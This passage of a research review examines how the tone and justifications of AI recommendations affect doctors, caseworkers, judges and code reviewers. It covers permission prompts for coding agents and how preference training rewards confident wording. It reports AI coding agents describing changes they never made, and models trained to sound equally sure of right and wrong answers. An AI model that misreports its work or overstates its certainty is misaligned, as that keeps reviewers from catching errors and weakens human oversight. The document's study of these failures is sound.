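The eardrum and mammogram experiments tested suggestions without written arguments. A language model can also give reasons that an expert finds plausible, even when its answer is wrong. Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital studied this with ten readers and 100 chest imaging cases. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, a report of their August 2026 paper in *Radiology*, describes a woman with a chest wall mass. The model wrongly suggested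 synovial sarcoma, a cancer. Its justification described a well-defined nodule spanning the lining of the lung and the space between the ribs. The justification scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of the five readers accepted the diagnosis.

Across the experiment, better justifications were associated with lower odds of rejecting a right suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) and higher odds of accepting a wrong one (1.71). Kim and colleagues found a similar general reduction in willingness to object when they added explanations for lay participants. The increase in acceptance was larger for wrong suggestions, so readers may also have become worse at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, but the published p-values don't establish that the increases differed.

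Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54). Suppose that a less expert reader accepts 40% of wrong suggestions, and that each odds ratio describes one step in expertise or in the quality of the justification. One step up in expertise would reduce acceptance to about 26%, and one step up in the quality of the justification would then raise it to 38%, close to the less expert reader's original rate.

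The odds ratio for quality is not an effect of tone, because a justification can score well by mentioning the relevant features of the scan, and a wrong diagnosis with many matching features is harder to reject. Song's team also didn't randomly assign good and bad justifications to the same suggestion, so the cases with convincing wrong justifications may have been ones that readers would have misjudged anyway. With ten readers, the estimate for expertise also depends heavily on who those readers were.

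Model confidence was also associated with successful collaboration (3.82), but less strongly among experts, perhaps because they relied on it less or could already handle cases where the model's confidence was low. Model confidence is often higher on easy cases, so the association doesn't show that a confident message improved anyone's judgment.

Experts can also affect the quality of the AI's advice. The low-accuracy model in Song's experiment, GPT-4o, received the images and was right in 27% of cases. The high-accuracy model, GPT-5, received radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right in 76%. AuntMinnie credits the descriptions for the improvement, but GPT-5 was also a more capable model. A brain MRI study by Severin Schramm and colleagues provides better evidence. According to AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much*, the model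 was more accurate when more experienced readers supplied its input, even though those readers gained less from its help. An inexperienced reviewer may therefore receive worse advice and be less able to judge it.

#### Sources that seem to support the answer

Chanda and colleagues found a similar pattern for citations in their experiment with CORA. CORA gave no written reasoning, so the tone of a justification can't have influenced the physicians. The table groups the physicians' decisions by whether they judged that any cited passage supported CORA's answer.

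| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted CORA's answer when it was right and they were wrong | Kept their own answer when it was right and CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The overall relative self-reliance of 64.6% therefore combines two very different situations. Physicians almost always kept their correct answer when the sources seemed irrelevant or inadequate, but they gave it up in 15 of 23 cases when a source seemed to support CORA's wrong answer.

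Most of the difference is a change in criterion. Physicians were far less willing to object when a citation seemed supportive (c of about 0.56) than when none did (about −0.91, counting the rejection of a wrong answer as a hit). Sensitivity also appears lower with supportive citations (d′ of 0.35 against 0.99), but there were so few wrong answers that this difference could be due to chance.

Physicians had good reason to treat apparent support as a good sign. In the disagreements where one side was right, CORA was right 84% of the time when a citation seemed supportive and 67% of the time when none did. Physicians would have been more accurate if they had relied on CORA more. They ended up with the right answer in 141 of these 219 disagreements, whereas always adopting CORA's answer would have made them right in 171. But the 48 errors they would then have accepted might matter more than the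 average case.

Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random, so the table doesn't show that citations changed anyone's mind. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing might have read an ambiguous passage as support for it. The researchers reminded physicians to judge the passage separately from the answer, but that may be hard to do. The 95% confidence intervals are 17.2% to 52.6% for the 34.8% figure and 79.2% to 100% for the 92.0% figure. The difference is large even allowing for this imprecision, but its exact size is very uncertain.

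The researchers describe relevant sources that don't establish the answer. For example, a passage about the right drug may not contain the evidence needed to choose a dose. An expert who recognises the drug, the disease and the guideline may still feel that the passage confirms the answer. In the experiments with lay participants, sources helped partly because people could use them to find contradictions. A relevant source with no obvious contradiction may mislead an expert more than having no source.

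#### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of alternatives

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) assigned different kinds of justification at random. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked alone and three had help from GPT-4. It gave one group a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and the third step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

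Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. Their accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than that of radiologists who worked alone, and 7.2 points higher than that of radiologists who saw a diagnosis with little explanation. Seeing a list of five diagnoses did not significantly improve accuracy over working alone.

The formats also differed in how often radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4. With step-by-step reasoning, they did so in 30.4% of cases. With a diagnosis and little explanation, the figure was 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the explanation was correct. With the list, it was 63.3% or 80.0%. The step-by-step text and the list were both about 200 words long, so length alone can't explain why radiologists repeated so many more errors with the list.

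Spitzer and colleagues argue that a step-by-step account lets a radiologist find the faulty step, whereas a list of five options gives an illusion of completeness. This fits Fok and Weld's claim that justifications help when people can verify them. It also suggests that a list of alternatives can be risky even though it makes the AI seem unsure, because a reader may take the first item as the answer and overlook an unlisted diagnosis.

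The formats themselves may not have caused all of this, for two reasons. First, GPT-4 made different errors in each format. Its first choice was wrong in seven of the 20 cases in the list format, and its diagnosis was wrong in four with step-by-step reasoning. The seven may have included mistakes that radiologists would have made on their own. Second, the researchers didn't collect radiologists' initial answers, so they counted a radiologist who independently reached the same wrong diagnosis as having followed the AI.

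When Spitzer and colleagues included only cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. Accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with little explanation. A separate analysis of all the cases, adjusted for GPT-4's errors, still favoured step-by-step reasoning. The advantage may be real, but radiologists clearly also benefited from the more accurate diagnoses that came with this format.

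Detailed reasoning doesn't always help physicians find errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study, physicians made a second attempt at a diagnosis after seeing a model's answer and a third after seeing its reasoning. When the model's response was biased, seeing the reasoning did not reduce the response's effect on their answers. The confidence intervals had upper limits in the thousands, so the study can't show whether the reasoning somewhat weakened or strengthened that effect. A physician who has already accepted a wrong diagnosis may read the reasoning as confirmation, which would explain why it didn't help.

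### When outcomes don't correct the AI

Feedback removed the influence of confident advisers in the body-weight experiments described earlier. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians learn from their patients' outcomes in the same way, using a fictional disease and an experimental treatment. An AI had supposedly classified 60 patients as highly or slightly sensitive to the treatment. Physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

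In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered, regardless of how the AI had labelled them. Physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the treatment's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

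The physicians' treatment choices helped to hide the AI's error. On average, they treated about 27 of the 30 patients labeled "highly sensitive", so about 19 of those 30 should have recovered. They treated about 17 of the other 30, so about 14 should have recovered. A physician who noticed only how many patients recovered in each group would have found the label accurate. To discover the error, a physician had to compare the two groups' recovery rates separately for treated and untreated patients.

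In the second experiment, the treatment was useless, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians still treated 78% of patients with the "highly sensitive" label and 37% of the others, and rated the treatment's effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, though the correct rating was zero. Treating more of the labelled patients didn't lead to more recoveries this time, but it meant that physicians saw many more recoveries after treatment in that group, where the AI had told them to expect it.

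Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier experiments with anonymous internet users, so they conclude that physicians, too, struggle to learn from such evidence. Physicians made the same kind of error, but the results don't show whether they made it to the same degree, because the researchers did not test the two groups side by side and the earlier task did not describe the classification as coming from an AI.

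The physicians also could not rely on medical knowledge, because the disease and the treatment were fictional. The researchers acknowledge that doctors usually have good reasons to trust an established classification, and some deference was sensible at the start. But that doesn't explain why the physicians still rated the treatment differently for the two groups after 60 outcomes. Their opinions of the AI's reliability had no detectable effect on how often they gave the treatment.

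The AI gave a label with no justification, so this experiment did not test tone directly. Its results do suggest why feedback may help reviewers less than it helped participants in the body-weight experiments, who saw the true answer. A physician who sees only how a treated patient did can't compare the AI's advice with the correct answer. If a confident AI persuades reviewers to act on wrong advice, their actions can remove the evidence that it was wrong.

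### How few experiments vary wording alone

None of these experiments changed only the wording of an AI's justification and measured how often professionals accepted its errors. Adam and colleagues came closest, but their instruction included a decision, which their flag did not. The formats in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment differed in length, content and accuracy. Song's and Chanda's teams compared justifications and sources that readers happened to see. The eardrum and mammogram experiments tested the effect of right and wrong suggestions.

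Francisco Calisto and colleagues studied tone itself in software for diagnosing breast cancer from medical images. Their 2023 conference paper compares an assertive agent with a more tentative, suggestive one. Calisto's own summary, *Personalized AI for Medical Diagnosis* (2023), describes the aim as adapting the agent's tone and explanations to the clinician's experience. Calisto, Abrantes and colleagues pursue the same idea in *Personalized explanations for clinician-AI interaction in breast imaging diagnosis*.

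The proposal is sensible in principle, because a junior doctor and a senior radiologist may need different explanations. But if an agent changes both its explanations and its tone, we can't tell how much of any difference in performance is due to tone. Fewer errors overall wouldn't establish that doctors were reviewing the advice more carefully either, because firm wording might make a junior doctor defer more often. In the mammogram experiment, the least experienced radiologists accepted the most wrong suggestions, so an assertive agent may be riskiest for them.

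A better test would give professionals the same right and wrong recommendations, with the same facts and sources, in different tones. The main obstacle is the number of professionals needed. If reviewers accepted 40% of wrong recommendations with neutral wording and 50% with confident wording, an experiment would need about 380 decisions on wrong recommendations in each tone to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each professional reviewed three wrong recommendations in one tone, as in the eardrum experiment, that would take about 130 people per tone, and probably more, because decisions by the same person tend to be alike.

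Showing that experts respond differently from lay people would be even harder. If confident wording had this 10-point effect on lay people and none on experts, researchers would need about 760 decisions on wrong recommendations from each group in each tone to have the same chance of detecting the difference. If each reviewer saw both tones, on different cases, the study would need fewer people, but reviewers could more easily notice the change in wording.

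## Observations of reviewers at work

Field studies show how professionals treat recommendations when a child's safety or a software release may depend on them. None of the studies described here varied the wording of a justification, and some of the systems gave no justification. The studies still help in judging the experiments, because reviewers at work have evidence, duties and time limits that laboratory participants lack.

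### Child welfare workers and a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that showed a risk score from 1 to 20 but gave no reasons for it. If the tool rated a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

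A fault then gave the tool some wrong inputs, often zeros in place of a family's real history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the scores on the screen. Workers' decisions matched the corrected scores better than the displayed ones. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% of cases for investigation if the corrected score was higher, and around 30% if it was not. They were less successful with scores that were too high, where a clear difference appeared only in the top band. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those mislabelled as mandatory.

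That last difference is small. If closing a mislabelled case counts as a hit, the hit rate was 43% and the false-alarm rate at most 34%, which gives a d′ of at least 0.24. But most of the scoring errors were small too, and a family that should have scored 17 instead of 18 may well have needed a visit.

Workers could override a wrong score without noticing that it was wrong. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so workers who relied on those would tend to disagree with a faulty score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access and the workers' experience of deciding without a tool both helped. They add that if the tool had displayed its inputs, workers might have spotted the fault, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records. The second possibility is the main worry about persuasive justifications, and this study couldn't test it.

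Among families whose corrected score made investigation mandatory, workers investigated about the same share whatever score appeared on the screen. That share had risen from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards, and De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the rise to the tool. It is unclear how the tool produced the increase if the displayed score made no difference to these cases.

The study also treats the tool's corrected score as the right answer, so it can't show whether workers noticed when a correctly calculated score was misleading. The results of investigations offer a partial check. Among investigated cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the agency went on to provide services in more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, and in 15% of the others. There are no such results for cases that workers closed.

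*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) avoided this gap by using hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. In a randomised trial of 4,681 children in a Colorado county, teams of about five workers could see a similar score for some families but not for others. Injury-related hospital admissions were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. A broader index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), so the evidence of a benefit is reasonable but not overwhelming.

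The teams investigated no more of the high-scoring children than they would have without the score, so obeying it does not explain this result. Their discussion notes suggest that the score prompted them to think about what had changed in a family since its earlier contacts with the agency. The teams also always knew the current allegation, which the tool did not use. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the tool would have done alone, but the trial had no group in which the tool made the decisions.

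### Judges with other aims

Judges in Virginia have also departed from risk scores, for different reasons. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied a score that recommended keeping low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. Judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations. Still, defendants who just qualified for one were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Defendants on either side of the cutoff should be much alike, so the recommendation itself probably caused most of the difference.

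Many of the departures involved young defendants, who reoffend more often but whom courts have long considered less blameworthy. Stevenson and Doleac's simulations suggest that full compliance would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration, relative to older defendants, by 15 percentage points, but the actual increase was 4 points. Judges were also more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores.

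Few of these departures look like error detection. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old deserves a second chance may agree that the risk is high. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that judges' systematic departures suggest other objectives, and they find no detectable gain in public safety. Such leniency would count as a mistake in an experiment that scored each decision against later reoffending, but might count as vigilance in one that measured resistance to advice.

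Call workers and judges both deferred less than the flight-simulator experiments would suggest, perhaps partly because the kind of task was different. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that research on automation bias has mostly used diagnostic tasks, such as identifying a fault, where a right answer already exists. Studies in which people ignore good algorithms have mostly involved forecasts of behaviour. Risk scores are forecasts, so the resistance of call workers and judges may not carry over to a radiologist reading a scan.

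### Clinicians who change an AI's stated certainty

Medical notes provide rare direct evidence of professionals editing the tone of AI text. At University of California Health, AI systems listen to consultations and draft notes, which clinicians revise before signing. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared drafts with final versions for 62,811 note sections. They looked mainly at reworded passages and excluded whole sentences that clinicians had added or deleted. In 7.65% of sections, rewording added hedges where there had been none, and in 4.99% it removed all hedges. By a separate measure of direction, 3,440 sections became less certain and 2,516 became more certain.

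These totals probably overstate the preference for hedging, because clinicians also made the passages longer. The reworded text grew by 43%, from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.45, while the number of hedges in it grew by 49%. Hedges per hundred words therefore hardly changed (2.9 before and 3.0 after). Added text of almost any kind would also tend to register as a shift towards uncertainty on the measure of direction, because 386 of the 536 terms that Zhou and colleagues searched for counted as uncertain and only 46 as certain.

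Individual substitutions are better evidence. Clinicians changed "likely" to "possibly" 71 times and "likely" to "possible" 20 times. Neither reverse change is among the ten most common substitutions, so each occurred at most 19 times. Some clinicians clearly notice and correct drafts that overstate certainty. But about 90% of sections had no hedging-related rewording, and the records can't show whether clinicians had approved the level of certainty in those drafts or had not thought about it.

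Clinicians are also unusually well placed to make these corrections, because they took part in the conversation that the AI summarised and they sign the result. In earlier interviews that Zhou and colleagues cite, clinicians described phrases such as "low suspicion" as legal protection, so a hedge may reflect caution about lawsuits as well as doubt about a diagnosis. Dermatologists' edits shifted most towards uncertainty, while endocrinologists' and urologists' shifted towards certainty on average. Zhou and colleagues did not assess whether the changes made the notes more accurate.

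Clinicians also notice the tone of AI-drafted replies to patients. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, some physicians disliked an "overly nice" tone, while another said the empathic tone made them feel better about sending the message. Clinicians vary in how much of a draft they keep. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that clinicians at one hospital started from the draft in 58% of cases, and those who kept more than a tenth of it kept 86% on average. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports low use in live pilots and edits to nearly every draft. The physicians' comments show that professionals sometimes judge AI text by its tone, although these drafts were replies to patients, not recommendations.

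### Approving AI-written code

Programmers propose changes to shared code through pull requests, which a colleague usually reviews before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Output per developer roughly doubled within ten months. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes did not rise.

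The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from one fell from 39% to 21%, although the figures above, taken alone, suggest that review held up. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. The company had also introduced AI reviewers, which covered 84% of pull requests by the end, so people may have had some reason to look less closely.

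A study by He and colleagues found that reviewers were not more lenient with AI-written changes than with others. Compared with changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written changes were about as likely to receive human review and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. However, human scrutiny declined across the company's work as a whole.

#### Descriptions of code changes

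A pull request's description serves as its justification. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) measured the descriptions of 33,596 pull requests from five AI coding agents, including their length, headings, lists and polite phrases. OpenAI's Codex used the most headings and lists, and people merged 82.6% of its pull requests. Cursor's descriptions were unusually polite. It had the second-highest merge rate, 65.2%, but also received the largest share of negative comments.

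Each agent has its own style, so comparing styles largely means comparing five products that also differ in the quality of their code and in who uses them. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that structure persuades reviewers or that politeness annoys them. The median Codex pull request reached a decision in 0.02 hours, or just over a minute, which is too little time for much review. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of fixes for slow software, suggests why. With Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, the person running the agent often controls the merge and treats the fix like their own work. The study found approval from someone else for 35% of agents' fixes and 53% of people's. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) similarly found that the submitter's characteristics predicted whether a pull request was merged better than any other group of features did.

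False descriptions are more informative than styles because a reviewer can check them against the code. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) used an automated score to find descriptions that did not match the code. People merged 28.3% of the pull requests with a serious mismatch and 80.0% of the others. The researchers also classified a broader set by hand, and the most common problem was a description of changes that the agent had not made.

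Most of that gap comes from GitHub Copilot, which produced 234 of the 406 serious mismatches and had only 3.4% of those merged. Many of these pull requests may have been unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty changes and phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". Without Copilot, reviewers merged about 62% of pull requests with misleading descriptions, compared with about 82% of the others. Some of the misleadingly described code may have been good, and about a quarter of the mismatches that the score identified were false alarms when Gong and colleagues checked a sample by hand.

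#### Permission requests

Coding agents can also ask for approval before each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar step, but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Users may reject a plan only because they want something changed, so the contrast doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully.

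Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic does not say it chose at random when the command appeared, so people who clicked quickly may be overrepresented in the later group. The testers were working in an artificial environment on code that wasn't theirs. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most of these requests with an automated check, which gave it an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

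If we use the 3% of requests that ordinary users reject as the false-alarm rate, the testers' d′ was about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5. These estimates are rough because the hit rate and the false-alarm rate come from different people. They suggest that the testers could somewhat tell dangerous commands from safe ones, but needed far more suspicion to object than participants in the tone experiments, whose criterion was about 0.4 with neutral wording.

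### Why acceptance records reveal so little

Organisations usually know how often reviewers accept an AI's recommendations, but seldom how often those recommendations were right. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show how many wrong recommendations reviewers accepted. The table shows three reviewers who each see 80 right recommendations and 20 wrong ones.

| Reviewer | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Acceptance rate |
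|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| Catches half the errors | 70 | 10 | 80% |
| Accepts four in five without reading | 64 | 16 | 80% |

If confident wording turned the first reviewer into the third, the acceptance rate would stay the same.

Later outcomes can fill in some of what is missing, but reviewers' decisions often determine which outcomes anyone sees. If a child welfare agency doesn't visit a home, it doesn't learn what an investigator would have found there. In software, a change is reverted only if someone notices a fault, traces it and decides that undoing the change is the best fix. If reviewers let through twice as many errors, but their colleagues also read less of the code and noticed half as large a share of those errors, the number of reverts would stay the same. He et al. therefore treat their stable revert rate only as evidence against a sudden drop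 in quality.

Even a record of human review can be wrong. *Merged, Not Measured* describes a project in which 220 of 283 pull requests from agents had a comment from a maintainer's account stating that AI agents had written the review. On 162 of those 220, it was the only comment from anyone other than the submitter.

### How work differs from the laboratory

Professionals know more than most experimental participants, so tone should affect them less when they can judge a justification's content for themselves. The experiments with clinicians only partly support this, since experienced doctors still accepted many wrong suggestions. Knowledge also gives reviewers aims of their own, so a judge who considers youth a reason for leniency is unlikely to change their mind because a risk report uses the word "clearly". The opposite argument, that professionals respond more to text in a familiar professional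 form, has little support beyond Langer's small questionnaire experiment.

Access to outside evidence should also weaken the effect of tone, and the field evidence is strongest on this point. Workers in both child welfare agencies had the allegation itself and could look up the family's history. The Colorado teams heard the allegation read aloud before anyone looked up the score, so they could form an impression first. But access alone isn't enough, since reviewers at He's company approved a growing number of pull requests without comment, even though every pull request includes the code it would change. Tone probably matters least where reviewers routinely see outside evidence, whatever the AI recommends. This is an inference, because neither agency's tool gave a justification in words.

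#### Accountability

Accountability could strengthen or weaken review. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which it reduced automation bias, and a clinician who must sign a note has good reason to remove an unjustified "likely". But people may be held responsible for departing from a recommendation as well as for the outcome. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for detaining someone who would not have. A low risk score may shield the judge from blame if the person released does reoffend. Virginia's separate score for sex offenders was meant to allow longer sentences for those at high risk, yet sentences fell overall after courts adopted it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest this protection from blame as one possible reason.

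A firmly worded justification might protect a reviewer better than a hedged one if the decision is later questioned, because it looks stronger in the file. Reviewers could then accept firmly justified recommendations more often without finding them more convincing. No study here tests this, and an experiment with anonymous participants would not detect it, because nobody will ask them to defend their decisions.

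#### Rarity of errors

Experimenters usually plant many errors, whereas a useful system may be wrong once in a hundred cases. Signal detection theory gives the criterion that minimises the expected cost of mistakes:

best c = (1 / d′) × ln[((1 − q) / q) × (F / M)]

Here q is the share of recommendations that are wrong, F is the harm from a false alarm and M is the harm from a missed error. If a missed error is ten times as harmful as a false alarm and 20% of recommendations are wrong, the reviewer from the first section, with a d′ of 1.09, should object often enough to catch 92% of the errors. If only 1% are wrong, the best policy for the same reviewer catches 6% of them. A low catch rate can therefore be a sensible response to rare errors, although that hardly excuses approving a command that anyone who read it would recognise as dangerous.

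When errors are rare, a given effect of tone could remove a larger share of the errors reviewers would otherwise catch. The shift in criterion that could explain Park and colleagues' results would lower the share of errors caught by about 7 percentage points, or about an eighth of the errors caught without it. If the same shift applied to Anthropic's testers, their catch rate would fall from 13.6% to about 10%, a loss of more than a quarter. It is unknown whether tone shifts the criterion by the same amount when errors are rare.

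#### Workload

Reviewers with a heavier workload have less time for each check, so they have more reason to choose which recommendations to check by how sure they sound. At some point, though, they stop reading justifications, and tone can no longer influence them. Tone might therefore have its largest effect on reviewers who are busy but still reading. This is an inference; the field studies show only that scrutiny tends to fall as the volume of AI work grows.

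He's company is the clearest case, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar trend in public code from AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. That gap disappears when the analysis weights results by contributor, so a few prolific users may account for much of it. Some reviewers do more work on AI code. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for code written by people.

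#### Long experience with one system

Most experiments last less than an hour, but a reviewer may use the same system for years. Reviewers might learn from feedback how far to rely on its wording, or they might stop noticing it. The field evidence is mixed, and it concerns reliance in general rather than wording. Virginia's judges appeared to use risk scores less over time. In software, *Merged, Not Measured* found that projects accepted more fixes from an agent such as Copilot or Devin when their record with that agent was better.

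The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who have used it about 750 times. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. Users who work this way may read fewer of the agent's justifications before it acts, which may make them less exposed to the tone but also less likely to catch a mistake in advance.

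Experience working without the AI may also matter. Allegheny County's call workers had learned to interpret family records without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired after the tool's introduction would override its errors as often.

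## How training shapes the tone of justifications

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the tone of each justification. In the workplace, both the tone and any link between tone and accuracy depend largely on how a company trained its model. If training rewards wording that people like, a system can end up sounding equally sure of its right and wrong answers. Tone then no longer helps reviewers spot errors, though they may still rely on it.

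### From ratings to wording

Companies usually start with a model that has learned to predict text and then adjust it using human judgments. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns from these choices to give higher scores to answers that people would be more likely to pick. The first model then answers many more questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. People never read most of the answers from this last stage.

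Reward models typically turn scores into predictions with this formula:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A half-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 62%, and a one-point lead raises it to 73%.

Suppose the raters' choices in effect give 1 point for a correct answer and 0.5 for confident wording. The system in the earlier example was right in 80 cases out of 100 and sounded confident in 64 of its right answers and 8 of its wrong ones. It would earn 80 points for accuracy and 36 for wording. Becoming more accurate is hard, but sounding confident every time is easy and adds 14 points. A confident recommendation would then be right 80% of the time instead of 89%, and a reviewer who accepts confident recommendations without checking them would miss all 20 errors instead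 of 8.

This happens because confident wording earns the same half point whether or not the answer is right. Raters could prevent it by penalising confident errors, but only the ones they notice. Suppose confident wording costs a point when the rater notices that the answer is wrong and earns half a point otherwise, while hedged wording earns nothing. Let p be the chance that the answer is right and d the share of wrong answers that raters notice. Confident wording then raises the expected score when

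(1 − p) × d < 1/3

If raters notice every error, confident wording raises the expected rating only when the answer is more than 67% likely to be right, so a confident tone is still evidence that the answer is right. If they notice half the errors, the threshold drops to 33%. If they notice fewer than a third, confident wording always raises the expected rating, even for a guess.

### What raters reward

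Human raters can miss far more than two thirds of the errors in language models' answers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative in some cases and cautious in others. Paid raters then checked the answers for several kinds of error, and the researchers checked a smaller sample themselves.

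| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to raters | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters reported the fewest factual errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. Even if every error the raters reported was real, they caught about 9% of the errors in those answers, compared with up to 57% in cautious ones. The instructions told raters to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned only £0.60 for checking a pair of answers for seven kinds of error.

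The 9% and 57% are rough estimates. The researchers' percentages are consistent with 14 faulty answers out of 57 and 6 out of 48, and the researchers knew what they were testing. The instructions also changed more than tone, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. Still, the gap between raters and researchers is large enough to suggest that raters who work quickly offer little protection against mistakes stated confidently.

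Raters also gave assertive answers higher marks for quality (a correlation of 0.68). Hosking and colleagues point out that the causation could run in either direction, because good answers may sound more assertive. In their model of the quality scores, factual errors lowered the score much less than a refusal to answer did.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined four public collections of human preferences that developers had used to train a reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Boosters, which are words like "clearly", were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). Raters liked plain statements best, so they were biased against doubt but not in favour of boosters. This fits Hosking and colleagues' quality scores, where cautious answers did worst and authoritative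 ones did only slightly better than ordinary ones.

The reward model trained on those collections had a much stronger bias than the raters' own choices showed. It gave short replies about capital cities an average score of 4.03 with plain wording, 0.82 with confident wording and −1.86 with hedged wording. Under the formula above, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged wording means that people would prefer the plain reply 99.7% of the time. Plain wording may suit questions about capital cities unusually well, so the gap could be smaller for longer answers. But the result suggests that training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong pressure on the model.

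A system can sound more certain if it drops hedges, even if it adds no boosters. In another part of the study, 25 people saw only the opening words of an AI's answers to hard geography questions and decided whether to rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on answers with plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers with confident openings, but relied on hedged answers only about 10% of the time. The neutral wording that experimenters use as a baseline may therefore sound confident to many readers.

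Zhou, Hwang and colleagues also compared models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families at different stages of training. When asked to state their certainty, the versions trained on human preferences used more boosters than hedges, while the other versions used more hedges. This pattern is expected if the prompt rules out a plain statement and the reward model scores hedges lower than boosters. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 sounded more assertive than a model from the company Cohere when raters judged their answers to be equally good, but this is weaker evidence because the two models differed in many other ways.

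#### Adjusting public rankings for style

Style also affects how models rank against each other. On the public website Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In 2024 its operators introduced "style control", which estimates how far an answer's length and formatting affect votes and removes that part from the ranking. In simplified form:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + w × (difference in style)

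If a model wins 60% of its votes against a rival, its log-odds of winning are about 0.41. If 0.25 of that comes from its longer, more heavily formatted answers, the remaining 0.16 means it would win 54% of votes if both models answered in the same style.

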